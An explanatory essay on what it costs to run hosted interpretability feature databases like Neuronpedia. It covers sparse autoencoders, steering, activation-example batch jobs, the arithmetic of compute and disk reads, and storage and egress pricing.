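# What it costs to host interpretability feature databases, and who pays

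## What a hosted feature database contains and does

A hosted feature database is a website that publishes measurements from inside language models. Visitors can look up a single internal component of a model, read text that activates it and, for some models, rerun the model with that component turned up or down. They don't need their own software or a GPU, the graphics processor on which most language models run. The sites support interpretability research, which tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

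The best-documented example is Neuronpedia, which Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started in 2023. Decode Research builds and operates it, according to the site's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025). Neuronpedia's code and data are public, so an outsider can work out fairly precisely what happens when a user clicks on something.

### Features, with one about cats

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) explain in an introduction to the subject that the model passes its input through a stack of layers, and that each layer outputs an activation, which is a long list of numbers for every token. The individual numbers, called neurons, are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features (some authors call them latents), which are directions in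 the activations that tend to be active on one recognisable kind of input.

The usual instrument for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of many. If *a* is the activation at one token, the SAE approximates it as

*a* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the feature directions, *b* is a constant, and each *f* is the strength of one feature on this token. The directions stay fixed after training. Nearly all of the *f*s are zero. The number of features, *n*, is the SAE's width.

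One example is feature 11195 in an SAE of width 16,384 that Google DeepMind trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a model of roughly two billion parameters that anyone may download. According to the SAE's file name, an average of 82 features are active per token, about half of one percent of the total. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the feature's label on Neuronpedia, "references to cats". The ten output tokens that the feature pushes up most are nine spellings of "cat" and "cats", followed by "feline". It is active on 0.177% of tokens. Neuronpedia took its sample from 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 4.7 million tokens, so if the percentage refers to that sample, the feature was active about 8,350 times.

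An SAE covers only one place in a model, called a hook point. Researchers therefore usually release SAEs in sets, according to Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder*, such as twelve for the twelve layers of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The same concept can then appear in several SAEs. Neuronpedia has a second record for cats at layer 23 of the same Gemma model, where the label adds "feral or stray cats". A third record comes from layer 20 of the larger Gemma 2 9B, in an SAE with 131,072 features, where the feature also makes the model more likely to output the Spanish *gatos* and the Indonesian *kucing*. The three features have separate records, and nothing in the SAEs links them.

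A transcoder is a sparse network closely related to the SAE. It uses features to imitate an MLP, the block in each layer of a language model that transforms each token's activations separately. A transcoder can therefore replace part of the model's computation, while an SAE only redescribes activations at one point. In *Circuit Tracing*, researchers at Anthropic replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features write to their own layer and several later ones.

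Visitors see each feature on its own dashboard. For the cat feature, the dashboard shows the label, the output tokens the feature makes more or less likely, the statistics, and a list of activation examples, each of which is a stored piece of text with the feature's strength on every token. Another language model writes the label after being shown the strongest examples. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* adds that programmers can get every record as plain data through a web address, and that visitors can try the feature on their own text in a box on the page. This helps them check the label, since one that fits the top twenty examples may fit little else.

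### Steering and attribution graphs

Steering changes a model's output by adding a feature's direction to its activations while it writes. In the best-known case, in 2024, Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's answers began to drift towards the bridge. By default, Neuronpedia's *Steering* changes the activation *a* to *a* + *s* × *d*, where *d* is the direction and *s* is a strength the visitor sets with a slider. With the cat feature, a positive *s* should turn the text towards cats, while a negative *s* pushes it away from them. Visitors can also supply their own vectors, or choose a method that caps the activation along a direction instead of adding to it.

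An attribution graph covers one output on one prompt. Neuronpedia describes it as a map of the interactions between the features active on that prompt, highlighting the chains that matter for the output. The sample prompt in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* is "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and one hopes the graph will show features for Dallas feeding features for Texas, which in turn feed the answer, Austin. The features come from transcoders, so feature 11195 could never appear in such a graph, although a transcoder feature for cats might. Graphs differ from dashboards in cost because nobody can prepare an attribution graph before someone types the prompt.

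### From GPT-2's neurons to forty-odd models

According to Lin's *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025), Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. It drew on data and code from OpenAI and on an earlier neuron viewer by the researcher Neel Nanda. Lin built a role-playing game around it in which players wrote explanations of neurons. They wrote more than 10,000, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's, but Lin concluded that the game served one narrow research question. In early 2024, under the direction of the researcher Joseph Bloom, Neuronpedia dropped the game and began hosting SAEs and tools for researchers. It added an API (an interface through which other programs can use the service) in March 2024.

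On 31 March 2025 Lin published the code and more than 4 terabytes of data covering 11 models. The data included over 60 million features, 50 million labels and 3 billion activation examples, or about fifty examples per feature. Two months later Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making attribution graphs, which people can explore on pages hosted by Neuronpedia.

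By late November 2026, Neuronpedia advertised "five+ terabytes" and listed 43 models, counting base and chat versions separately. They include Pythia-70M, with 70 million parameters, Llama 3.3 70B, with a thousand times as many, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is larger still. A release that month also brought back neurons, adding 8.6 million of them with 1.3 million labels from the community. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* also lists more than 36,000 attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, in 37 models.

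### The parts of the service

The code divides into services that can each run alone. Neuronpedia described them as follows in April 2026.

| Part | What it does | When it has work |
|---|---|---|
| Web application | Serves the pages and the API | On every request |
| Postgres database | Stores features, activation examples, labels, user accounts and lists | On nearly every request |
| Inference server | Holds one model and its SAEs in memory; steers, tests visitors' text, searches by running text through the model | When a visitor needs the model itself |
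| Labelling server | Writes labels and scores them, with a library from the research group EleutherAI | When someone orders a new label or score |
| Graph server | Computes attribution graphs | When someone submits a prompt for a graph |

Postgres is a standard open-source database program, and the web application is ordinary too. A developer could run both without knowing what an SAE is. The three servers below them are more unusual, and Lin has since rebuilt their core. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) presents the new engine, interp-engine, which now runs all of Neuronpedia's live work, including steering and circuit tracing.

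The system also includes a batch job that visitors never interact with. It runs sample text through the model, records what each feature does, and stores the results in the database before anyone opens the page.

### Two requests

The address of the cat feature's dashboard contains the model, the SAE and the number 11195. When a visitor opens the page, the web application uses these to look up the feature's label, statistics and activation examples in Postgres, then sends them to the browser. Neuronpedia doesn't need to run Gemma 2 2B, or even store a copy of it, to show the page.

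Now the visitor clicks on "Steer", sets a strength and types a message. The web application cannot produce a reply from the database, so it passes the request to the inference server that has Gemma 2 2B in memory. The server runs the model on the message and generates a reply token by token, adding the cat direction at layer 12 each time. It also generates a reply without the addition, because Neuronpedia always shows the default and steered models side by side. The sample request in Neuronpedia's guide sets a limit of 48 tokens per reply, so one click can generate up to 96 tokens. Running the model on a visitor's own text at the moment of the request is called live inference, and it occupies part of a GPU while it runs.

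Neuronpedia saves steering results in the database, so reloading one or opening a shared link uses no GPU time. Neuronpedia estimates that without the saved copy, the visitor would wait about ten seconds longer, or much longer if the GPUs were busy. It does not save one-off tests from the dashboard's text box, which use the GPU only briefly.

Only some searches need the inference server. A visitor who searches the labels for "cat" also gets "feline" and "tabby", because the web application compares meanings instead of spellings. It sends the search word to OpenAI, which returns a list of 256 numbers representing the word's meaning, and then compares those numbers with the stored labels. This comparison needs no interpretability model. Finding which features respond to a sentence the visitor types does require the inference server.

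A feature browser can work without an inference server. Anyone who installs Neuronpedia on a laptop and imports some data can browse features, but they can't steer the model until they add an inference server. On the public site, EleutherAI's SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B have had dashboards to browse, while Neuronpedia's *Multi TopK SAE for Llama3.1-8B* listed live search as not enabled, with an invitation to ask the team for it.

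### Four kinds of cost

Reading and running put different items on the bill. For a service that operates over some period,

total cost = one-off computation + storage × time + GPU-hours kept available + people

One-off computation covers the batch job and the first round of labels. The operator pays for it once per SAE, and the results last as long as the SAE is of interest. Storage is charged per gigabyte per month. The third term is the number of hours the GPUs are switched on, whether or not anyone is steering, multiplied by their hourly price. The cost of people covers the engineers who build the pages, load the data and repair things. Cloud providers also normally charge by the gigabyte for sending data out to visitors (egress), and this cost fits best beside storage.

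The first two terms grow with the number of features, because every feature needs its own examples, label and database record. One SAE of width 16,384 on each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers produces 425,984 records. Widening the SAEs to 131,072 produces eight times as many for the same model.

GPU-hours rise with the number of models, because each model needs its own inference server, even if few people use it. Adding another SAE to a model that is already running takes some extra GPU memory but no new server. A model with 70 billion parameters also needs far more GPU memory than one with two billion.

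Neuronpedia's published figures are consistent with this split. Between March 2025 and November 2026, its list of models roughly quadrupled, while its data went from "4+" to "five+" terabytes. This is weak evidence, because both sizes are rounded and the models may not have been counted the same way each time. But the figures suggest that a catalogue can add many models without storing much more data, if most of them come with few SAEs or mainly serve tools that compute results live.

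Extra visitors add little to the hosting bill until the GPU server is full. Someone reading a dashboard adds a database query and some outgoing data. Another person steering adds nothing to the GPU bill while the server has time to spare, because the operator is already paying for the hour. Once the server is full, the operator has to make people wait, rent a second server or turn requests away. Neuronpedia limits steering requests to 240 an hour.

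Staff costs seem to depend more on how often researchers invent a new kind of object to host than on any of these counts. When Neuronpedia took in AxBench, a Stanford project, it had to add "concepts" as an alternative to SAE features, with ways to search and explore them. Lin wrote in 2025 that the database's structure had been changing significantly from week to week, and that such collaborations scaled badly because they depended on the team's own engineering time. The team put most other major changes on hold for two months to prepare the code for release.

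## Computing the activation examples in advance

Before anyone can open the cat feature's dashboard, the batch job has to process the whole SAE that contains the feature. Neuronpedia publishes instructions for the job, using an SAE for Gemma 2 2B as the example, and estimates that it takes 30 minutes to a few hours per SAE, depending on hardware and model size. According to Decode Research's *SAEDashboard* (2024), the program that does most of the processing began as an attempt to reproduce feature pages published by Anthropic, and it builds on an earlier tool by the researcher Callum McDougall.

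### One run, step by step

The person running the job first uploads the SAE to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and adds an entry for it to SAELens, a library for loading SAEs. The entry specifies the SAE's model and hook point and sets its features' address on Neuronpedia.

For the text, Neuronpedia advises using the model's own training data where possible. Google has not released Gemma's training data, so the example uses a version of the Pile, a public text collection, without copyrighted material. The choice of text affects what the dashboards can show. For instance, a sample of web pages contains no examples for a feature that responds to the opening of a chat reply. For gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, Neuronpedia prepared separate examples from chats and from other text.

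The sample in the instructions is 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 3,145,728 tokens, which is two thirds of the sample behind the cat feature. The program sends 128 prompts at a time through the model and keeps each token's activation at the hook point. The SAE's encoder then turns each activation into feature strengths. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, explain how this works in the SAEs that Google DeepMind trained for Gemma 2, which include the one with the cat feature. For feature *i* and activation *a*, the encoder computes

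*z*ᵢ = *e*ᵢ · *a* + *c*ᵢ

Here *e*ᵢ is a list of numbers as long as *a*, and *c*ᵢ is a constant. Both stay fixed after training. Each feature has its own threshold, and its strength is *z*ᵢ if *z*ᵢ exceeds that threshold and zero otherwise.

The program does this for 128 features at a time, probably to save memory. The strengths of 128 features on all 3.1 million tokens take up 1.6 gigabytes, at four bytes each. Those of all 16,384 features in the cat feature's SAE would take up 206 gigabytes, more than most GPUs can hold.

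With one batch of strengths in memory, the program selects the strongest activation examples and some weaker ones, so that a reader can see whether the feature still responds to the same thing when it is only slightly active. It also counts how often each feature is active and builds the histogram. According to Neuronpedia, a feature for the word "run" in GPT-2 Small was active on 0.010% of a sample of this size, or about 300 tokens. If it has the usual fifty or so examples, they make up about a sixth of the activations the job found for it.

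Computing the list of output tokens that a feature affects doesn't require any text. OpenMOSS's *Analyze Sparse Autoencoders*, a guide to another research group's version of the same job, describes the calculation. The program multiplies the feature's direction *d* by the model's unembedding matrix, the table that converts the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For the "run" feature, the top scores are 4.27 for "run", 2.74 for "runs" and 2.08 for "Run". OpenMOSS expects clearer lists from features in later layers. The "run" feature comes from the start of the model, but its list is still clear, probably because GPT-2 uses the same table to read tokens in and to score them at the end.

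The program writes all of this to files, and a second script converts them to Neuronpedia's format. Then someone uploads the files to Neuronpedia's cloud storage, and an administrator can import them into a database. Outsiders can do everything before the upload themselves, but they have to email the team about the upload. *SAEDashboard* covers only one layer's features at a time, so a cross-layer transcoder for the twelve layers of GPT-2 Small needs twelve runs.

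Labelling comes after the examples are computed, because the labelling model has to read the examples. EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features with its method would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did somewhat better. Earlier methods cost about $200,000. At EleutherAI's rates, labelling one SAE of width 16,384 would cost $14 or $93, and labelling one with a million features would cost about $900 or $5,900. Both models are old, so today's prices will differ. Operators may also pay for labels more than once. In late 2025, Neuronpedia redid many of its labels for Gemma 2 with a new method for reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Scoring the labels is an added expense, and it costs even more than writing them, as Lin and Chanin (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders*.

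### Where the time goes

A language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Lieberum and colleagues list Gemma 2 2B at 2.6 billion parameters, so the model's share of the work is

2 × 2.6 billion × 3.1 million ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations

The encoder needs two operations per token for every number in each *e*ᵢ, and activations in Gemma 2 2B are 2,304 numbers long. At width 16,384, its share is

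2 × 2,304 × 16,384 × 3.1 million ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁴ operations

which is only 1.5% of the model's. The widest SAEs for this model have 1,048,576 features, 64 times as many, and at that width the encoder needs nearly as many operations as the model.

A GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations a second would finish the model's share of the computation in under three minutes and the widest encoder's share in another two and a half. The instructions, however, give an estimate of at least half an hour.

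The program probably spends the rest of the time moving data. The instructions begin by deleting a folder of cached activations, so the program evidently saves the activations to disk after running the model. Since it handles 128 features at a time, it would have to reread the whole cache for each new batch. The cache is 14.5 gigabytes in the 16-bit format that the instructions set for the model. The table shows the total reading time if the disk delivers two gigabytes a second.

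| | Width 16,384 | Width 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations, model | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Operations, encoder | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Time computing | 3 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Batches of 128 features | 128 | 8,192 |
| Data read from the cache | 1.9 terabytes | 119 terabytes |
| Time reading | 15 minutes | 16.5 hours |

The imbalance has little to do with Gemma. Suppose the GPU performs *F* operations a second, the disk delivers *R* bytes a second, and each batch has *m* features. For *T* tokens with activations of length *n*, reading the cache once takes 2*nT* ÷ *R* seconds and encoding one batch takes 2*mnT* ÷ *F*. The sample size and the activation size cancel, which leaves

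time reading ÷ time encoding = *F* ÷ (*m* × *R*)

With the numbers above, the ratio is about 390. Encoding would take as long as reading only if each batch had 50,000 features. Even including the three minutes the model takes, reading takes longer than all the computation once an SAE has more than about 3,000 features, as nearly every SAE on Neuronpedia does.

The example SAE in the instructions has 32,768 features, so it needs 256 batches and 31 minutes of reading. That matches the low end of the half-hour estimate, but the match depends on the assumed disk speed. A computer with enough ordinary memory could keep the 14.5 gigabytes there after the first read and pass them to the GPU perhaps ten times faster. The million-feature SAE would then take under two hours instead of most of a day.

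The cache is still worth having because without it the program would have to run Gemma again for each batch, which would take almost six hours at width 16,384 and over two weeks at the greatest width. Larger batches would help more. With 1,024 features per batch, the program would read an eighth as much data, but the activation strengths would need 13 gigabytes of GPU memory in addition to what the model and the SAE use. Neuronpedia tells users to leave the batch size at 128 features.

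The main Gemma Scope release has more than 400 SAEs. At half an hour to three hours per SAE, a full set of dashboards would take 200 to 1,200 hours on one machine. Lieberum and colleagues trained several versions of each SAE with different numbers of active features, over 2,000 SAEs altogether, and dashboards for all of them would take five times as long.

### Features the sample misses

Three million tokens is a small sample for rare features. If a feature is active on a fraction *p* of all tokens, the chance that *N* tokens contain no example of it is

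(1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ *e*^(−*pN*)

where *e* is the constant 2.718. A feature that is active once in a million tokens has a 4% chance of ending up without an example. For a feature that is active once in ten million tokens, the chance is 73%.

The formula treats every token as a separate draw, so it underestimates the chance of finding no example in real text, where a feature's activations can cluster. A feature for a chess opening might be active five times in one prompt and then nowhere else in fifty million tokens. It still averages one activation per ten million tokens, but it has only a fifth as many separate chances to be sampled, and the probability of finding no example rises to 94%.

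Wider SAEs have more rare features. The cat feature's SAE has 82 features active per token, so its average feature is active on 0.5% of tokens. If an SAE with a million features also had 82 active per token, the average would be 0.008%. Lieberum and colleagues found that most features became rarer as the width of SAEs for Gemma 2 9B grew from 16,384 to 524,288 features, although a cluster of extremely common ones remained. Those common features pull the average up, so the typical feature is active less often than the average.

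Rare features may be some of the easier ones to explain. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) had a language model label features of Gemma 3 1B, then tested whether it could use each label to pick out the texts that activated the feature. It did slightly better on features that activated less often. If this pattern extends to features that activate once in ten million tokens, a small sample of text will miss features that are easy to explain.

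Other groups use more text. OpenMOSS gives one example configuration with 10 million tokens and another with 100 million, and its sample output comes from a run over 473 million, which is 150 times Neuronpedia's sample. With 100 million tokens, a feature that is active once in ten million should have about ten examples. But most of the extra examples are of features that already have plenty. The feature in OpenMOSS's sample output, which responds to stopping conditions in games and computer programs, was active 1,207,198 times.

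The cost of the job rises in proportion to the amount of text processed. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one example of a feature that activates once in ten million tokens, the operator needs 30 million tokens, nearly ten times the usual sample. For the million-feature SAE, that would increase the processing time from 16.5 hours to six and a half days.

A feature without examples can still have a record with its output tokens, since these come from the weights alone, but the labelling model then has no text to work from. Lin and Chanin accidentally found a possible way round this with natural language autoencoders. Each is a pair of models, one that turns an activation into a description and one that turns the description back into an activation. When Lin and Chanin gave the first model only a feature's direction, it sometimes produced a reasonable label. They say they don't know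 why this works.

### Training an SAE takes a thousand times more text

Training the SAE also means running a model over text and saving its activations. The published figures for training are enormous and easy to mistake for the cost of hosting. A dashboard needs every activation together with the words around it, because a token alone means little to a reader. Training doesn't need those words because, as OpenMOSS explains, it treats activations from all positions in a text alike, so the software can break the texts up and shuffle the pieces.

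Training also needs far more activations. Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE of width 16,384 on 4 billion tokens, each of the widest on 16 billion, and each of the rest on 8 billion. Even 4 billion tokens is about 1,300 times the dashboard sample. For Gemma 2 9B, storing the activations for 8 billion tokens at one hook point took about 100 tebibytes (a tebibyte is about 1.1 terabytes). The project stored about 20 pebibytes in total, or about 20,000 tebibytes.

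They kept so much because they estimated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them. They also wanted to reuse the same activations to retrain SAEs with different settings. They would prefer to generate activations on the fly if disk space were limited, the disks were slow, or they knew the exact settings in advance.

Disk speed limits SAE training much as it limits the dashboard job, because an SAE does little computation for each byte it reads. To avoid waiting for data, one training run on Gemma 2 9B needed more than a gibibyte (about 1.07 gigabytes) per second from disk. The paper's other figures are consistent with this. Eight of Google's TPU chips processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds, or about 91,000 activations a second. Each activation has 3,584 four-byte numbers, so the chips used 1.3 gigabytes a second.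 To share the reading, servers loaded the data for one hook point into memory, and several training runs took their batches from there.

In total, the project used over 20% as much computation as OpenAI spent training GPT-3. By the same arithmetic, computing dashboards for the 400 SAEs in the main release would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly one three-thousandth of the project's total.

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 (2025) covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes for it, five times as much as for the first release, and trained over a trillion parameters. Cross-layer transcoders were particularly difficult because every feature needs a separate direction for each layer it writes to, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. A 26-layer model has 351 pairs of reading and writing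 layers, compared with 26 for ordinary transcoders. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

Future projects may be able to store fewer activations. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) reports that the quality of an SAE depends mainly on how many different activations it is trained on, and that beyond a certain point, reusing stored activations works as well as adding new ones. The experiments covered several kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models.

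Neuronpedia pays for none of this when another lab trains the SAEs. It receives the finished weights, and its whole public dataset is about one twenty-thousandth the size of what Google DeepMind stored for Gemma Scope 2.

### A trillion-parameter model

Gemma 2 2B fits easily on one GPU, but Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, needs at least eight. In *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes how it collected activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking on 3 billion tokens of text to train an SAE. A dashboard job on a model of this size would involve most of the same problems.

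At what Goodfire calls a naive rate of 100 tokens a second, processing 3 billion tokens would take 347 days. Goodfire therefore modified SGLang, a program for serving large models to many users at once. The modified version processed 14,000 tokens a second on an eight-GPU machine while capturing activations. Ten such machines finished in about six hours, or 480 GPU-hours, and the compressed activations took up about 33 terabytes.

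That rate also gives a check on the Gemma estimate. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its parameters on each token, so 14,000 tokens a second is roughly 110 trillion operations a second per GPU, close to the 100 trillion assumed above.

The techniques that make serving programs fast also make activations hard to collect. To keep the GPUs busy, SGLang joins tokens from unrelated requests into one long list, so the capture code has to record which text each activation came from. SGLang also cuts long prompts into chunks and processes them separately. The activations for one document then arrive in several pieces, and the code has to work out where each piece belongs. A mistake in either step would make a dashboard highlight the wrong words.

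The model is so large that its weights are split across eight GPUs, each of which computes part of the result. Code that copies activations from every GPU gets eight fragments if it runs before the GPUs combine their results, and eight identical copies if it runs after. Goodfire collected activations just after the MLP, when the results were already combined, so it didn't have to assemble the fragments itself.

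The activations also have to be moved off the GPU without delaying the model. Goodfire's code first copies them to a reserved area of GPU memory, which is quick. A separate process then moves them to main memory, and another sorts them by document, compresses them and writes them to disk. Goodfire prepared all the texts beforehand, including any that Kimi was supposed to have written, so the model only had to process them. Generating text is much slower because the model produces tokens one at a time.

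Dashboards would take little computation even at this scale. At 14,000 tokens a second, Neuronpedia's usual sample of 3.1 million tokens would take less than four minutes on one eight-GPU machine, or about half a GPU-hour. Loading a trillion parameters could easily take longer. By Goodfire's ratio, the compressed activations would take up about 35 gigabytes. An operator would also need a trained SAE, access to a machine with eight large GPUs, and capture software that works with a fast serving program. The software, at least, is becoming easier to get. Lin's open-source interp-engine reads activations at 34 kinds of hook point while running at close to normal serving speed.

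## Storing and delivering the records

The batch job calculates the strength of every feature on every token in its sample, then discards nearly all of those numbers. It keeps the rest for web pages, which must load them quickly, and for researchers, who must be able to copy them in bulk. These two uses require different kinds of storage at very different prices.

### What one record holds

A feature's record contains its label, activation examples and histogram, along with the output tokens the feature pushes up or down. For one feature in the first layer of Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia lists "localctx" and "Harlequin" among the tokens pushed up, and "ModelSerializer" among those pushed down. The page also gives the SAE's file name, its hook point and the text sample the examples were drawn from. These details are the same for all 16,384 features in the SAE, so the database needs only one copy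 of them.

The totals that Lin published in March 2025 give the average size of a record:

4 terabytes ÷ 60 million features ≈ 67 kilobytes per feature

3 billion examples ÷ 60 million features = 50 examples per feature

67 kilobytes ÷ 50 examples ≈ 1.3 kilobytes per example

Each example takes up at most 1.3 kilobytes, because the label, histogram and token lists use some of the 67 kilobytes. If an example includes all 128 tokens of its prompt, it has about ten bytes per token, enough for a piece of a word and a short number. These estimates are rough because Lin gave the total as "4+" terabytes, and the same data takes up more room in a database than in compressed files.

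Much of the space probably goes to repeated text. Fifty examples for each of 16,384 features make 819,200, but the usual sample has only 24,576 prompts. If every example carries its own copy of the text, the average prompt appears 33 times in the records of a single SAE. Storing each prompt once would save space, but the database would have to look up fifty texts whenever someone opened a dashboard.

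Keeping every activation would take far more space, at least if done naively. At two bytes per number,

60 million features × 3.1 million tokens × 2 bytes ≈ 380 terabytes

That is nearly a hundred times the size of the published dataset. But almost all of those numbers are zeros, which a program can leave out. In the cat feature's SAE, an average of 82 features are active per token, or 258 million non-zero strengths over 3.1 million tokens. Storing each strength in two bytes and its position in the text in four would take 1.5 gigabytes, or 94 kilobytes per feature. If every SAE on Neuronpedia were like this one, a complete set for 60 million features would take less than 6 terabytes. An operator could therefore keep every non-zero activation in little more space than the selected examples already use, although showing a dashboard would take more work.

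### What the selected examples leave out

The cat feature was active about 8,350 times in its sample, so a dashboard with fifty examples shows 0.6% of them. A researcher might want every token on which the feature reached at least half its maximum strength. The histogram gives a rough count of those tokens, but the texts containing them are no longer available.

Database researchers worked on this problem before SAEs became popular. *MISTIQUE* (Vartak, da Trindade and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for storing the activations of image classifiers and other models. To save space, the system can reduce each activation to a single bit that records whether it is above a chosen threshold. This suits a method that looks only at the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations, but the original values are lost, so nobody can apply a different threshold later. A less lossy option stores each activation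 as one of 256 levels, which takes a quarter of the usual space. Vartak and colleagues point out that a colour display can't show more than 256 shades of one colour, and the same limit applies to a dashboard that highlights tokens by strength.

Questions about two features are also hard to answer from selected examples. To find out how often the cat feature and a dog feature are active on the same token, a researcher needs all the activations of both, because the fifty examples for each may have no prompts in common.

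The strongest examples in a small sample aren't the strongest overall. Suppose an operator repeats the job with ten times as much text, of which the old sample is a random tenth. Each of the new top twenty examples has a one in ten chance of having been in the old sample, so about eighteen will be new. *Sampling for Deep Learning Model Diagnosis* (2020) explains that this bias has no easy statistical correction, because removing it from a top-twenty list would require the activations for the entire dataset, which are too numerous to generate or store.

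Short prompts also limit what the examples can show. The record for the Gemma 2 9B feature above and one that Neuronpedia made for Gemma 2 2B both list an SAE context size of 1,024 tokens, but the dashboard prompts are only 128 tokens long. If a feature responds to a name that first appeared 500 tokens earlier, no example in either sample can reveal that.

Keeping all the non-zero strengths would solve the problems with thresholds and pairs of features, but it wouldn't help with text outside the sample. If the sample has no medical notes or Finnish poetry, someone has to run the model again to test them. *Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research* gave another reason for the live tests on dashboards, which was that the strongest examples "can be misleading".

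### A database for pages, object storage for files

Neuronpedia keeps the records that its website reads in a Postgres database and its bulk files in object storage, which stores whole files under fixed web addresses. The copy of its setup guide on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, links to the bulk files in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon's S3 service.

The database costs more because it can search its records. It keeps indexes, which are sorted lists of where each record is stored, so it can fetch the fifty examples for feature 11195 without reading through all three billion. At 20 bytes per entry, an index of all the examples would take up 60 gigabytes. Label search takes up another 51 gigabytes, because each of the roughly 50 million labels has a list of 256 four-byte numbers. A computer also has to run at all times to answer queries. Object storage doesn't require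 the operator to run a computer, but it can only return a file to someone who knows the file's address.

Cloudflare's *Pricing* lists object storage at $0.015 per gigabyte per month, with no charge for egress (data transferred out). Storage on Amazon's S3 costs $0.023 per gigabyte per month in Northern Virginia, according to How-To Geek's *AWS S3 Pricing Explained*. Amazon's price page, *Amazon S3*, uses an egress rate of $0.09 per gigabyte in an example from Ireland, and Last Week in AWS uses the same rate for two American regions. The table applies these prices and ignores free allowances.

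| | Amazon S3 | Cloudflare R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Storing 5 terabytes for a month | $115 | $75 |
| Downloading all 5 terabytes once | $450 | Free, apart from small read charges |
| Sending a million records of 67 kilobytes | $6.40 | $0.36 |
| Storing 380 terabytes for a month | $8,700 | $5,700 |

Fast storage costs several times more. AWS charges $0.30 per gigabyte per month for a service that keeps small, frequently used files on high-performance storage, so 5 terabytes would cost $1,500 a month. That price is for file storage, not a database. Postgres can run on cheaper disks, but the operator also pays for the computer attached to them.

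Label search needn't cost much. AWS sells a service that searches by meaning, using vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning). In one of its pricing examples, the bill for 50 million vectors and a million searches a month is $178.61, including $11.76 for storage. Each vector in that example has 1,024 numbers, four times as many as Neuronpedia's, and each search returns 10,000 results. With Neuronpedia's shorter vectors and a normal page of results, the bill would be about $43 a month at the same prices, not counting uploads.

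On S3, downloading the whole dataset once costs as much as storing it for four months, or as much as the egress for 75 million dashboard views. If ten research groups each downloaded it in the same month, they would add $4,500 to the operator's bill, compared with $115 for storage.

AWS doesn't charge for transfers from S3 to its other services in the same region, even when they belong to someone else's account, so a researcher who rents an AWS machine in Northern Virginia can copy Neuronpedia's files to it without adding egress to Neuronpedia's bill. A file owner can also have AWS bill downloaders for requests and transfer, but then every downloader needs an AWS account. Moving the files to a provider with free egress would be simpler for downloaders.

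### Why bulk files replace API calls

Anyone can fetch a feature's record through Neuronpedia's API, but downloading many records as files is much faster. The records for an SAE with 16,384 features total about 1.1 gigabytes, which takes a minute and a half to download over an ordinary connection of 100 megabits a second. Fetching them one by one through the API, at five requests a second, would take 55 minutes, and fetching the records of all 60 million features that way would take 139 days.

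The egress charge is about ten cents per SAE whether a user requests the features in a loop or downloads a bulk file, since the data is the same. But the loop puts more load on the database. Each request makes the web application look up a feature and its fifty examples, so the full loop fetches more than 800,000 examples from Postgres while other people are trying to open pages. A bulk file comes straight from object storage, and the database does that work only once, when somebody creates the export.

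Neuronpedia has asked people several times to download its export files instead of requesting features one at a time through the API. Its *API and Exports* page offers complete exports for some SAEs "to avoid hammering our server", and the team can usually prepare others within 48 hours of an email. In May 2026, when Lin and Chanin announced SAEs for eight more models, they asked readers not to "hammer the API" for individual features. They added that Neuronpedia limits the rate of requests, so a long loop of requests will eventually return errors.

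Besides reducing the load on the server, the files let researchers count how many labels mention cats, compare two SAEs, or sort features in a way the website doesn't offer. People who run their own copy of Neuronpedia can import the same files into a local database. Decode, the organisation behind the site, describes the code and data as MIT-licensed, which lets others copy and republish them. However, the files don't include labels that visitors have added since the export.

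### Storing a result or computing it again

An operator could also store nothing and run the model whenever somebody opened a dashboard. Storing a result is cheaper if

*P* × *G* < *C* × *n*

where *P* is the price of storage per gigabyte per month, *G* is the result's size in gigabytes, *C* is the cost of computing it once, and *n* is the expected number of reads per month.

Vartak and colleagues use a similar rule in MISTIQUE, but they measure the benefit in time. For each stored result, their program calculates

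*γ* = (time to rerun − time to read) × number of reads ÷ size

and stores the result if *γ* is above a threshold the user chooses. They give 1,000 seconds per gigabyte as an example, meaning that the user will give up a gigabyte of disk to save 1,000 seconds of waiting. Rebuilding the cat feature's record would take about three minutes of computing, and the record takes up 67 kilobytes. Even if only one person ever opens it, *γ* is about 2.7 million.

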